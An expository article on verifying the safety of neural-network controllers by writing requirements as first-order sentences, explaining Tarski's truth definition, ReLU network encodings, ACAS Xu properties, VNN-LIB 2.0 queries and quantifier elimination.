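# First-order safety sentences for learned controllers: what truth in a mathematical structure certifies about behaviour

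## Controllers, sentences and truth in a structure

A controller is a function that maps an observed state to an action. In a learned controller, the function is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. One way to show that such a controller is safe is to write the safety requirement as a sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), describe the controller and its surroundings as a mathematical structure, and determine whether the sentence is true in that structure. Neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of trained networks, already works this way, although its papers seldom use logicians' vocabulary. That vocabulary goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who in the 1930s precisely defined truth for the sentences of a formal language.

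### Learned controllers and the limits of testing

A robot drives straight towards a wall. It is x metres away, with x between 2 and 10, and must not come closer than 2 metres. Its controller reads x and outputs how far to move forward, 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) metres. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore moves forward 2 metres when x = 6 and stays still when x = 2. This controller is a neural network with a single unit, which has input weight 1, bias −2 and output weight 0.5.

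Controllers in practice read many numbers at once, compute a new action at fixed intervals and hold it constant in between. Engineers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights to raise a numerical reward. This is useful where good behaviour is hard to program but easy to score. However, raising the reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) names household robots, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants among the uses now becoming feasible. It also lists the known weaknesses of these networks, which are hard to interpret, do badly in settings unlike their training data, and can go wrong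 when someone tampers slightly with an input.

Engineers usually test a controller, but Gokavarapu (2025) objects in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that testing samples only finitely many points and so cannot guarantee that a property holds for every input in a range. The robot's single sensor has only 8,001 possible readings between 2 and 10 metres when rounded to the millimetre, so an engineer could test them all. With ten such sensors, there are about 10³⁹ combinations, which is too many to test.

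Random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a fault occurs in a fraction r of the inputs, N independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies this formula to world models that language models write as code. Suppose the robot's controller were correct everywhere except on a stretch 0.8 millimetres wide, a spike that a handful of ReLU units with large weights can produce. Then r is one in ten thousand, and ten thousand random tests would miss the fault about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would require about 46,000 tests. The inputs met in deployment may also differ from a random sample. In the cases that paper examines, a planner that optimises against a flawed model ends up in exactly the region the tests missed.

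In general, even a very long series of tests cannot settle the matter. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that, for a class of agents that operate on an unbounded grid, no algorithm can take two agents and return a finite input length such that agreement up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm solves for all programs. The alternative is to examine the particular controller. Someone who knows the robot's formula can see that between 2 and 10 metres the next distance lies on a straight line, so checking the two ends settles every point in between. No number of tests would justify that conclusion for someone who sees only the outputs.

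*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) shows what can be learned by examining a controller's internals. Its experiments used two small models that steered from camera images in a simulator. One had trained only in clear conditions, the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The researchers took pairs of frames from the same camera position and drew a straight line between them in the space of images, so that a single number set the strength of the disturbance. A verifier, a program that tries to decide whether a network has a stated property, then bounded the steering error over the whole line at once. It correctly predicted every outcome on the simulated highway and flagged possible failures in conditions that nobody had test-driven. According to the paper, a few minutes of verification cover more than a test programme's lifetime of driving, but only for a narrow aspect of automated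 driving and only for conditions that have first been described as a mathematical set.

Testing can handle larger and messier systems than verifiers can, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) acknowledges. A failed test is conclusive, but the value of a passed test depends on which conditions were chosen.

### Signatures, structures and sentences

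We need a language to state a claim about every input. A formal language starts from a signature, the list of relation, function and constant symbols that its sentences may use. The signature does not give these symbols meanings. For the robot, the signature can contain the relation symbol ≤, the function symbol +, a symbol for multiplication by each rational number, a constant symbol for each rational number, and a function symbol u for the controller.

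A structure is a domain together with a fixed meaning for every symbol of the signature. The domain is the set of things that "for all" and "there exists" range over. The meaning of a symbol, called its interpretation, is a relation on the domain, a function on the domain, or an element of it. In the robot's structure, R, the domain is the set of real numbers, ≤ and + have their usual meanings, and u denotes the function that takes each number x to 0.5·ReLU(x − 2).

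The domain stays wide, and the sentence restricts distances to those of interest, between 2 and 10. The interval from 2 to 10 can't itself be the domain, because a function symbol must have a value in the domain for every input from the domain, and 6 + 7 falls outside the interval.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a compact grammar for linear real arithmetic, which is first-order logic over the real numbers with addition, order and multiplication by constants only. Terms stand for numbers. A term is a rational constant, a variable multiplied by a rational constant, or the sum of two terms; for the robot we also allow u(t), where t is a term. The simplest formulas, the atomic ones, compare two terms: t₁ ≤ t₂. From formulas φ and ψ one can then form ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") and ∃x φ ("there exists an x such that φ"). Nothing else is necessary,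 because the other familiar expressions are abbreviations:

- "φ and ψ", written φ ∧ ψ, is short for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ);
- "if φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ;
- "for all x, φ", written ∀x φ, is short for ¬∃x ¬φ.

The formula x ≤ 10 is neither true nor false until x has a value. Logicians call x a free variable in it, and they call a formula without free variables a sentence. The robot's safety requirement is a sentence:

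∀x ((2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 2 ≤ x − u(x))

Here x − u(x), short for x + (−1)·u(x), is the robot's distance from the wall after it moves. In words, a robot that is 2 to 10 metres from the wall will still be at least 2 metres from it after moving. The formula is a universal sentence, meaning that it consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a condition without quantifiers.

### Tarski's clauses

Truth for such sentences is defined through satisfaction, a notion that applies to formulas with free variables as well as to sentences. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, explains that truth can't be defined directly by building up from shorter sentences, because the parts of a sentence may not be sentences themselves. For example, removing "for all x" from the robot's sentence leaves a formula with a free variable, which has no truth value. In its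 modern form, satisfaction relates a structure, a formula and an assignment, which is a function that gives each variable an element of the domain as its value. Four clauses define satisfaction for the grammar above.

The clause for atomic formulas first gives each term a value. A variable gets its value from the assignment, a constant gets its value from the structure, and a compound term gets its value by applying the function its symbol denotes to the values of its arguments. An assignment satisfies t₁ ≤ t₂ exactly when the values of t₁ and t₂ stand in the relation that ≤ denotes. For example, if an assignment gives x the value 6, then in R the term u(x) has the value 2 and x − u(x) has the value 4. Since 2 is at most 4, the assignment satisfies 2 ≤ x − u(x). No other clause uses the meanings of ≤, + or u.

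An assignment satisfies ¬φ ("not φ") exactly when it does not satisfy φ. There is no third possibility, such as "unknown". A verifier may stop without an answer, but the sentence it was checking is still either true or false.

An assignment satisfies φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") exactly when it satisfies at least one of the two. In Tarski's example, numbers satisfy "x is greater than y or x is equal to y" if they satisfy either part. Safety requirements nearly always have the form "if the state is in this range, then the action is acceptable". Since "if φ then ψ" is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ, any state outside the range satisfies the requirement automatically. For example, if 1 metre from the wall is outside the range, a robot that starts there does not violate the requirement, however it behaves.

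An assignment satisfies the existential formula ∃x φ exactly when the domain contains an element r such that the assignment, changed only by giving x the value r, satisfies φ. The element r needs no name in the language, and nobody has to be able to find it. For example, r can be √2 when the domain is R, even though the signature has constants only for rational numbers.

A sentence has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it, and it is true in the structure, or none does, and it is false. We use "not", "or" and "there exists" for convenience. Gómez-Torrente (2019), in *Notes to Alfred Tarski*, gives the same definition for a structure with "not", a conditional and "for all".

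Tarski took about two decades to settle the phrase "in the structure". He proved results about truth in a structure in a seminar at the University of Warsaw between 1927 and 1929, and the difficulty of putting them in a satisfactory mathematical form led him to look for a precise theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alfred Tarski*). His long 1933 paper, published in Polish, deals almost entirely with languages whose sentences already have fixed meanings. In the one place where he let the domain vary, he wrote of a sentence's "correctness" in a domain and kept the word "truth" for the domain of all individuals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tarski's Truth Definitions*). Historians still disagree about how much of the later notion the paper contains. Hodges claims that it does not really define truth in a structure, and Gómez-Torrente has criticized that claim (Stanford Encyclopedia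 of Philosophy, *Notes to Alfred Tarski*).

Model theory, the branch of logic that studies structures, needed a more flexible definition of truth. Its languages contain symbols that get a meaning only when someone applies them to a particular structure, just as + stands for different operations in different groups. Today's definition is based on one that Tarski and his colleague Robert Vaught published in *Arithmetical Extensions of Relational Systems*, which is dated 1956 in the encyclopedia and 1957 in a 1967 review of the paper. This flexibility is very useful for learned controllers, because engineers can retrain a network, and so give the symbol u a new interpretation, without changing the safety sentence.

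### Evaluating the robot's sentence

With its "for all" and its conditional written out, the robot's sentence has the form ¬∃x ¬(¬G(x) ∨ S(x)). G(x) is the guard, 2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10, and S(x) is the safety condition, 2 ≤ x − u(x). The evaluation runs from the inside outwards. Here are the results for five assignments:

| Value of x | Travel u(x) | Next distance | Satisfies G(x)? | Satisfies S(x)? | Satisfies ¬G(x) ∨ S(x)? |
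|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | no | yes | yes |

The table covers only five numbers, so we use algebra for the rest. Let r be any real number that is at least 2. Then r − 2 is not negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the robot travels 0.5(r − 2) = 0.5r − 1 metres. Its next distance is r − (0.5r − 1) = 0.5r + 1. By the atomic clause, r satisfies S(x) exactly when 2 ≤ 0.5r + 1, which holds exactly when r ≥ 2. So every number from 2 to 10 satisfies S(x), and by the clause for "or" it satisfies ¬G(x) ∨ S(x). Every number below 2 or above 10 fails the guard, so it satisfies ¬G(x), and by the same clause it also satisfies the disjunction.

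That covers the whole domain, so no real number satisfies ¬(¬G(x) ∨ S(x)). It follows that no assignment satisfies ∃x ¬(¬G(x) ∨ S(x)), by the clause for "there exists", and that every assignment satisfies the whole sentence, by the clause for "not". The sentence is therefore true in R.

The sentence is false for a sufficiently aggressive controller. If we replace the factor 0.5 with an arbitrary number k, the next distance for x ≥ 2 is 2 + (1 − k)(x − 2), so the sentence is true when k is at most 1 and false when k is larger. With k = 1.5, a robot at 4 metres travels 3 metres and ends up 1 metre from the wall. The number 4 is a counterexample because it satisfies the guard but fails the safety condition. Verifiers generally search for such counterexamples. In Gokavarapu's formulation, the verifier looks for an input in the permitted range whose output violates the requirement, and the network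 is safe on that range exactly when no such input exists.

### True, valid and provable

People who say that a property of a network "has a proof" or "holds mathematically" may mean any of several things. The calculation above established that the robot's sentence is true in one structure, R.

A sentence is valid when it is true in every structure that interprets its symbols. "For all x, x ≤ 10 or not x ≤ 10" is valid, since the clauses for "not" and "or" make it true whatever ≤ denotes. The robot's sentence is not valid, because it is false in the structure that keeps the real numbers and the usual ≤ and + but has u denote the function that returns 1 for every input. This controller always moves the robot forward by a metre, so a start at 2 metres leads to a next distance of 1 metre. A safety sentence should not be valid, since a valid one would hold for every possible controller and so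 carry no information about the one on the robot.

Provability is defined by axioms and rules, without reference to structures. Tarski, in *Truth and Proof* (1969), describes a formal proof as a finite sequence of sentences, ending with the sentence to be proved, in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can check each step. By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a first-order sentence is provable from given axioms exactly when it is true in every structure in which the axioms are true. The robot's sentence therefore cannot be proved from axioms about ≤ and + alone, because those axioms are also true in the structure with the one-metre controller, where the sentence is false. If we add an axiom that specifies u, namely that u(x) is 0 for x up to 2 and 0.5x − 1 from there on, the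 proof takes a few lines. A machine-checked proof about a network therefore always has a description of that network among its premises.

A sentence can also be true in a structure without being provable from the axioms chosen for it. For the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, no set of axioms that a machine can recognise proves all the true sentences and no false ones. Tarski notes in the 1944 paper that the only exceptions to this result are very elementary theories. Linear real arithmetic is one of them, and Bollig gives an algorithm that decides whether each sentence in it is true.

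As Tarski stresses in *Truth and Proof*, defining truth does not give us a workable test for it. His example is the theorem that the three bisectors of every triangle meet in one point. The definition only establishes that the sentence is true if they always meet and false if they do not, and we need geometry to find out which. For the robot, one line of algebra settled whether the sentence was true, but a network with millions of weights needs a verifier.

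Whoever or whatever does that work can begin only after somebody has fixed the domain, the meaning of the symbols and the sentence itself. The domain here is the real numbers, so distances can be of any size and no sensor rounds them. Most importantly, the symbol u means exactly 0.5·ReLU(x − 2). The sentence covers a single move from a start between 2 and 10 metres, and takes x − u(x) as the robot's final position whether or not its wheels slip.

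## Writing a network and its safety property as a sentence

The robot's safety sentence contains the symbol u, whose meaning, 0.5·ReLU(x − 2), comes from the structure. We can also write that meaning into the sentence itself. The equation y = u(x) holds exactly when

∃h (((x − 2 ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (x − 2 > 0 ∧ h = x − 2)) ∧ y = 0.5·h)

Here h is the output of the ReLU unit, and the two sides of the "or" are its two cases. We write t₁ = t₂ for t₁ ≤ t₂ ∧ t₂ ≤ t₁, and t₁ > t₂ for ¬(t₁ ≤ t₂), so the formula belongs to linear real arithmetic. The same method works for ReLU networks of any size.

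### Translating a network layer by layer

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applies ReLU to the sum. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Bollig turns such a network into a formula one neuron at a time. Let s be a neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, and let y be its output. A neuron without ReLU, as in most output layers, becomes the equation y = s. A neuron with ReLU becomes a case split:

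(s ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (s > 0 ∧ y = s)

"And" joins the formulas for the neurons within each layer and the formulas for the different layers. The hidden values, which one layer passes to the next, have their own variables, with "there exists" in front. For any given input, only the hidden values that the network computes satisfy the formula. Bollig proves, by induction on the number of layers, that an input and an output satisfy the formula exactly when the network maps that input to that output.

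One of Bollig's examples is a small network that computes the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and it outputs the first plus the second minus the third. Its formula, which we can call M(x₁, x₂, y), is:

```
∃h₁ ∃h₂ ∃h₃ (
    ((x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂))
  ∧ ((x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (x₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = x₂))
  ∧ ((−x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (−x₂ > 0 ∧ h₃ = −x₂))
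  ∧ y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ )
```

The claim that the network computes the maximum is then a sentence:

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀y (M(x₁, x₂, y) → (x₁ ≤ y ∧ x₂ ≤ y ∧ (y = x₁ ∨ y = x₂)))

Three case splits allow eight combinations. The second and third splits both depend on the sign of x₂, however, so four cases cover every input:

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂, x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ | 0 | x₁ |
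| x₁ > x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −x₂ | x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ > 0 | 0 | x₂ | 0 | x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −x₂ | x₂ |

In every row y is the larger of the two inputs, so the sentence is true over the real numbers.

The formula needs only one case split per neuron, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the network. But the number of combinations of cases can double with every neuron, so these sentences can take a lot of computation to decide. The translation relies on the fact that the graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, involve the exponential function, for which linear real arithmetic has no symbol.

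Sentences that spell out every neuron quickly become unreadable. Bollig therefore defines neural network logic, which extends linear real arithmetic with atomic formulas of the form N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ), where N is a particular network. An assignment satisfies such a formula exactly when N maps the values of x₁, …, xₘ to the values of y₁, …, yₙ. For ReLU networks, these formulas add no expressive power, since we can always replace them with the neuron-by-neuron translation.

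### Four kinds of property

From here on, x stands for a whole list of inputs and y for a whole list of outputs. The most common kind of safety property bounds the outputs over a region of inputs:

∀x ∀y ((N(x) = y ∧ P(x)) → Q(y))

P describes the region and Q the acceptable outputs. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, argue that this form suits controllers particularly well. Sensor readings such as speed and distance have a physical meaning, so engineers can say which ranges matter. They also usually want to rule out dangerous actions without prescribing a single correct one, so Q allows any of several actions.

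Bollig gives a second network with the same layout as the maximum network but different weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to approximate the maximum fairly well. The sentence "if both inputs are between 0 and 10, the output is at most 10.5" is false, because the network outputs 10.853 for (10, 0). This is the largest output in the region, so the sentence becomes true if we raise the limit to 11.

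Robustness means that a small change in the input makes at most a small change in the output. Its local version concerns the surroundings of one chosen input a, for which the network's output b is already known:

∀x ∀y ((N(x) = y ∧ |x − a| ≤ ε) → |y − b| ≤ δ)

The global version compares every input in a region R with all of its neighbours:

∀x ∀x′ ∀y ∀y′ ((N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ R(x) ∧ |x − x′| ≤ ε) → |y − y′| ≤ δ)

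The condition |x − x′| ≤ ε means that each input differs by at most ε, which linear inequalities can express. Straight-line distance would require squares, which linear real arithmetic lacks. The robot's controller satisfies the global sentence with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, since its output never changes by more than half the change in its input. A sensor error of 10 centimetres therefore changes the robot's travel by at most 5 centimetres.

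Many networks choose among classes, such as types of traffic sign. For these, "the network picks the same class" replaces |y − y′| ≤ δ, and the global sentence can easily be too strong. If the region is connected and the network picks at least two classes in it, the region contains pairs of inputs, as close together as we like, that get different classes, so the sentence is false however good the network is. One remedy is to let R contain only separate points, such as the training images, which is Bollig's example. Another is confidence-based robustness, which permits changes of class close to a boundary. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list it among recent properties that complicate specification.

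Independence from a sensitive input is a kind of fairness. In Bollig's example, a network decides whether to grant a loan, and the decision should not depend on gender or ethnicity:

∀x ∀x′ ∀y ∀y′ ((N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y′ ∧ R(x) ∧ R(x′) ∧ K(x, x′)) → C(y, y′))

K(x, x′) means that the two applicants agree on everything except the sensitive inputs, and C(y, y′) means that the two outputs pick the same class. The sentence rules out only direct dependence on the sensitive inputs. A network could satisfy it and still disadvantage women through an input correlated with gender, such as occupation.

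Equivalence compares two networks on the same input:

∀x ∀y ∀y′ ((N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = y′ ∧ R(x)) → C(y, y′))

If this sentence is true, engineers can replace a large network with a smaller one within R. Anything they have proved about the large network's choices there also holds for the smaller one.

An output bound and local robustness each need one copy of the network in the formula. Global robustness and independence from a sensitive input each need two copies, because they apply the same network to two inputs. Equivalence needs one copy of each network. A second copy doubles the number of case splits, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) could prove global robustness only for small networks.

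### Property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* also contains one of the best-known specifications of a neural controller. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory to hold it. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and use less than 3 megabytes.

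Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn necessary), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best advisory. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

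Property 1 concerns another aircraft that is far away and much slower. In that situation, the score for clear of conflict must be at most 1500. The inputs are as follows:

| Input | Full range | Range in property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet | at least 55,947.691 feet |
| θ, direction of the other aircraft | −π to π radians | any |
| ψ, heading of the other aircraft | −π to π radians | any |
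| v, own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | at least 1,145 feet per second |
| w, other aircraft's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | at most 60 feet per second |

Katz and colleagues list only the limits in the last column for this property. A test file in the code repository of Frama-C, a platform for analysing software, makes the full ranges explicit. With y₁ as the score for clear of conflict, the sentence is:

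```
∀ρ ∀θ ∀ψ ∀v ∀w ∀y₁ … ∀y₅ (
  ( N(ρ, θ, ψ, v, w) = (y₁, …, y₅)
    ∧ 55947.691 ≤ ρ ∧ ρ ≤ 60760
    ∧ −p ≤ θ ∧ θ ≤ p ∧ −p ≤ ψ ∧ ψ ≤ p
    ∧ 1145 ≤ v ∧ v ≤ 1200
    ∧ 0 ≤ w ∧ w ≤ 60 )
  → y₁ ≤ 1500 )
```

The constant p is a decimal approximation of π, which is not rational.

The distance of about 17 kilometres is strangely precise because it was converted from a round number in rescaled units. Engineers rescale the inputs before passing them to the network, and Alberti (2021), in *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, gives the property in the rescaled units, with a minimum distance of exactly 0.6 and limits of 0.45 and −0.45 on the two speeds. A sentence about feet and seconds therefore holds only if the conversion is right. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the separation between the quantities people care about and the numbers a network takes as input.

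Katz and colleagues proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, but their solver timed out on the other four, so the experiment did not show whether the property holds for those four.

Even where property 1 is true, the network may still advise a turn, because the property limits the score for clear of conflict but does not require that score to be the lowest. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires that clear of conflict never get the highest score, which would make it the worst action. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks checked. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was nevertheless acceptable, since the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the counterexamples showed that the requirement was badly chosen. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, was an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned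 to retrain the network.

### From a sentence to a query

Verifiers usually take the negation of a universal sentence as their input. The sentence ∀x ∀y ((N(x) = y ∧ P(x)) → Q(y)) is false exactly when some values of x and y satisfy

N(x) = y ∧ P(x) ∧ ¬Q(y)

This formula is a query with no quantifiers, because the verifier treats every free variable as a number to find. The translation puts "there exists" in front of the hidden values, so the verifier can treat them as numbers to find too, and the query needs no quantifiers for them.

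If the verifier finds values that satisfy every condition, the query is satisfiable and the values are a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on the input values. If no such values exist, the query is unsatisfiable and the universal sentence is true, which is the desired result.

For property 1, the condition y₁ ≤ 1500 becomes y₁ > 1500. Here is the core of the query in VNN-LIB 2.0, the current version of the standard query language for neural network verifiers, for a network that reads its inputs in physical units:

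```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))
(assert (>= X[0] 55947.691))
(assert (>= X[3] 1145.0))
(assert (<= X[4] 60.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1500.0))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so X[0] is the distance and Y[0] is the score for "clear of conflict". A complete query also has a line for the version and assertions for the remaining limits.

A single property may need several queries. *Verifying a specification*, part of the manual for Vehicle, a more readable specification language, notes that verifiers often do not support "or". Property 5 of ACAS Xu requires strong right to have the lowest score when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The property is violated if weak right, weak left, strong left or clear of conflict has a lower score. Without "or", each of these four cases needs its own query, and the property is true only if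 all four queries are unsatisfiable.

Mistakes in a query can also produce a false sense of safety. If someone types a lower limit for the distance that is greater than the upper limit, no input satisfies both, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network. The corresponding universal sentence is then true, but only because it covers no inputs.

### What a query means in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB lets different verifiers read the same query. The network is in a separate file, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four shortcomings of the first version. It had no formal syntax, so developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered queries correctly. It also could not specify what type of number a verifier should use, and each query could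 refer to only one network with one input and one output.

Because of the last restriction, users could not state global robustness or equivalence directly. They had to merge the networks into a single file first, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. Cordeiro and colleagues add that users had to negate universal properties by hand, and that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines in the language.

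Version 2.0, released in December 2025, supports several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). A query can now state that two declared networks are the same, as global robustness requires, or that they have the same layout but different weights, as happens after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verification much faster, because a verifier can reuse results from one network when it analyses the other.

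The formal semantics was difficult to define because the meaning of a query depends on an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. ONNX also keeps changing, and its documentation describes some operations only loosely. For convolution, a standard operation in image processing, Cordeiro and colleagues found one sentence, which mentions an input and a filter but never defines the output.

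Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything that a network format must supply before a query has a meaning. The list includes:

- the types of number that the format allows, and the set of values that belongs to each type;
- the mathematical function that each network file computes;
- the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic for those numbers.

Given a query, a network file for each declared network, and a value for each input, the functions from the network theory determine all the outputs and any hidden values that the query mentions. Each comparison in the assertions is then true or false under the network theory, and the usual rules for "and" and "or" give the truth value of each assertion. The query is satisfiable if some choice of input values makes all the assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

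This is very close to Tarski's definition. The network theory and the files together serve as a structure, since they fix a domain and the meanings of the symbols. The values of the inputs and outputs form an assignment. A different network theory can change the answer, just as a different structure can. For instance, a query over 32-bit floating-point numbers has a finite domain, but a query can also use the type "real", as the example above does. The query file does not name the ONNX version, which the verifier reads from the network file. Roy and colleagues therefore stress that both versions should be recorded with every result.

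They also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. This rules out ambiguities that readers of an ordinary document might miss, and it gives developers a basis for proving their verifiers correct. The Agda definition does not itself prove any verifier correct or supply the missing semantics of ONNX. A working group formed in 2024 to define part of that semantics, but according to Roy and colleagues it had not announced a release date.

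### Properties that do not fit

Some properties are first-order sentences but not queries of this kind. For example, we may want to know whether the robot's controller can produce every travel distance from 0 to 4 metres:

∀y ((0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 4) → ∃x (2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10 ∧ u(x) = y))

The sentence is true, and neural network logic can express it, but a VNN-LIB query cannot. The sentence has "there exists" after "for all", and a query can only express that a single set of values satisfies all the constraints. The requirement that every state have a safe action has the same form.

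Failure rates are a more serious omission. An engineer may accept a controller that fails in fewer than one in a million encounters. To state this, we need a probability distribution over encounters and a way to refer to the probability of a set of them, and linear real arithmetic has no symbols for either. A universal sentence is false if it has even one counterexample, so its truth value doesn't distinguish a controller that fails once in a million encounters from one that fails in half of them. Cordeiro and colleagues treat languages for probabilistic properties as a separate line of research.

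Finally, "for all" ranges over the domain, and the domain here contains numbers. Controllers are functions, so no sentence of this kind can begin "for all controllers". If the layout of a network is fixed, we can get part of the way by treating its weights as variables. For the robot, we can turn the earlier result about an arbitrary factor k into a sentence:

∀k ∀x ((k ≤ 1 ∧ 2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 2 ≤ x − k·(x − 2))

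This sentence covers infinitely many controllers, but it multiplies two variables, k and x, so it is outside linear real arithmetic. It still doesn't cover networks with a different layout.

Claims about all controllers are useful when a network is one component of a larger program. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about such a program into three steps. The first establishes a property of the particular network, which a verifier can do. The second shows that every network with that property, together with the conversion of its inputs and outputs, makes an acceptable component. The third shows that the program is safe with any acceptable component. The second and third steps are claims about all functions of a certain kind, and people prove them in a richer logic. The Vehicle language supports this division by passing verified network properties to Agda, where users can prove the rest.

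## Deciding whether the sentence is true

Under Tarski's definition, ∃x φ is true when some element of the domain satisfies φ. If the domain is finite, a program can check this by trying each element. The robot's domain is the set of all real numbers, so this search might never end. The alternative is to convert the sentence into an equivalent one that has no quantifiers and only compares particular numbers. Logicians call a kind of arithmetic decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly reports whether any given sentence in it is true.

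### Quantifier elimination

The robot's safety sentence requires that every start between 2 and 10 metres from the wall lead to a next distance of at least 2 metres. Its negation asserts that a counterexample exists. With the controller written out, and h for the output of the ReLU, the negation is:

∃x ∃h (2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10 ∧ ((x − 2 ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (x − 2 > 0 ∧ h = x − 2)) ∧ x − 0.5·h < 2)

A counterexample must fall under one side of the "or", so we can treat the two sides separately. On each side h equals a simple expression. Substituting that expression removes h and leaves conditions on x alone:

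- If the ReLU is off, h = 0 and the next distance is x. The conditions are 2 ≤ x, x ≤ 10, x ≤ 2 and x < 2.
- If the ReLU is on, h = x − 2 and the next distance is 0.5x + 1. The conditions are 2 ≤ x, x ≤ 10, 2 < x and 0.5x + 1 < 2, and the last of these amounts to x < 2.

Each case is now a list of lower and upper bounds on x. Some real number satisfies them all exactly when no lower bound conflicts with an upper bound. In both cases x would have to be at least 2 and less than 2, which would require 2 < 2, so the negation is false and the safety sentence is true.

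This way of removing a variable is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It replaces "there is an x between these bounds" with comparisons between the bounds, and it is correct because there is a real number between any two different real numbers. It would fail over the integers, because 2 < 3 but no integer lies strictly between 2 and 3.

If the bounds contain other variables, elimination produces a condition on those variables. Suppose we want to know which safety margins d the robot's controller guarantees. The formula ∃x (2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10 ∧ x − u(x) < d) is true when the controller violates the margin d, and eliminating x gives d > 2. The controller therefore guarantees every margin up to and including 2 metres, but no larger margin.

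Sentences with several quantifiers need the same step for each quantifier, starting with the innermost, with "for all" rewritten as "not, there exists, not". One example is the claim that the robot can produce every travel distance from 0 to 4 metres, which no VNN-LIB query can express. Its inner part, ∃x (2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10 ∧ u(x) = y), reduces to 0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 4. The claim then becomes "for all y, if y is between 0 and 4, then y is between 0 and 4", which is true.

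The drawback is that eliminating a variable can lengthen the list of comparisons. Ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds yield a hundred comparisons, and if these still contain variables, the next elimination starts from the longer list.

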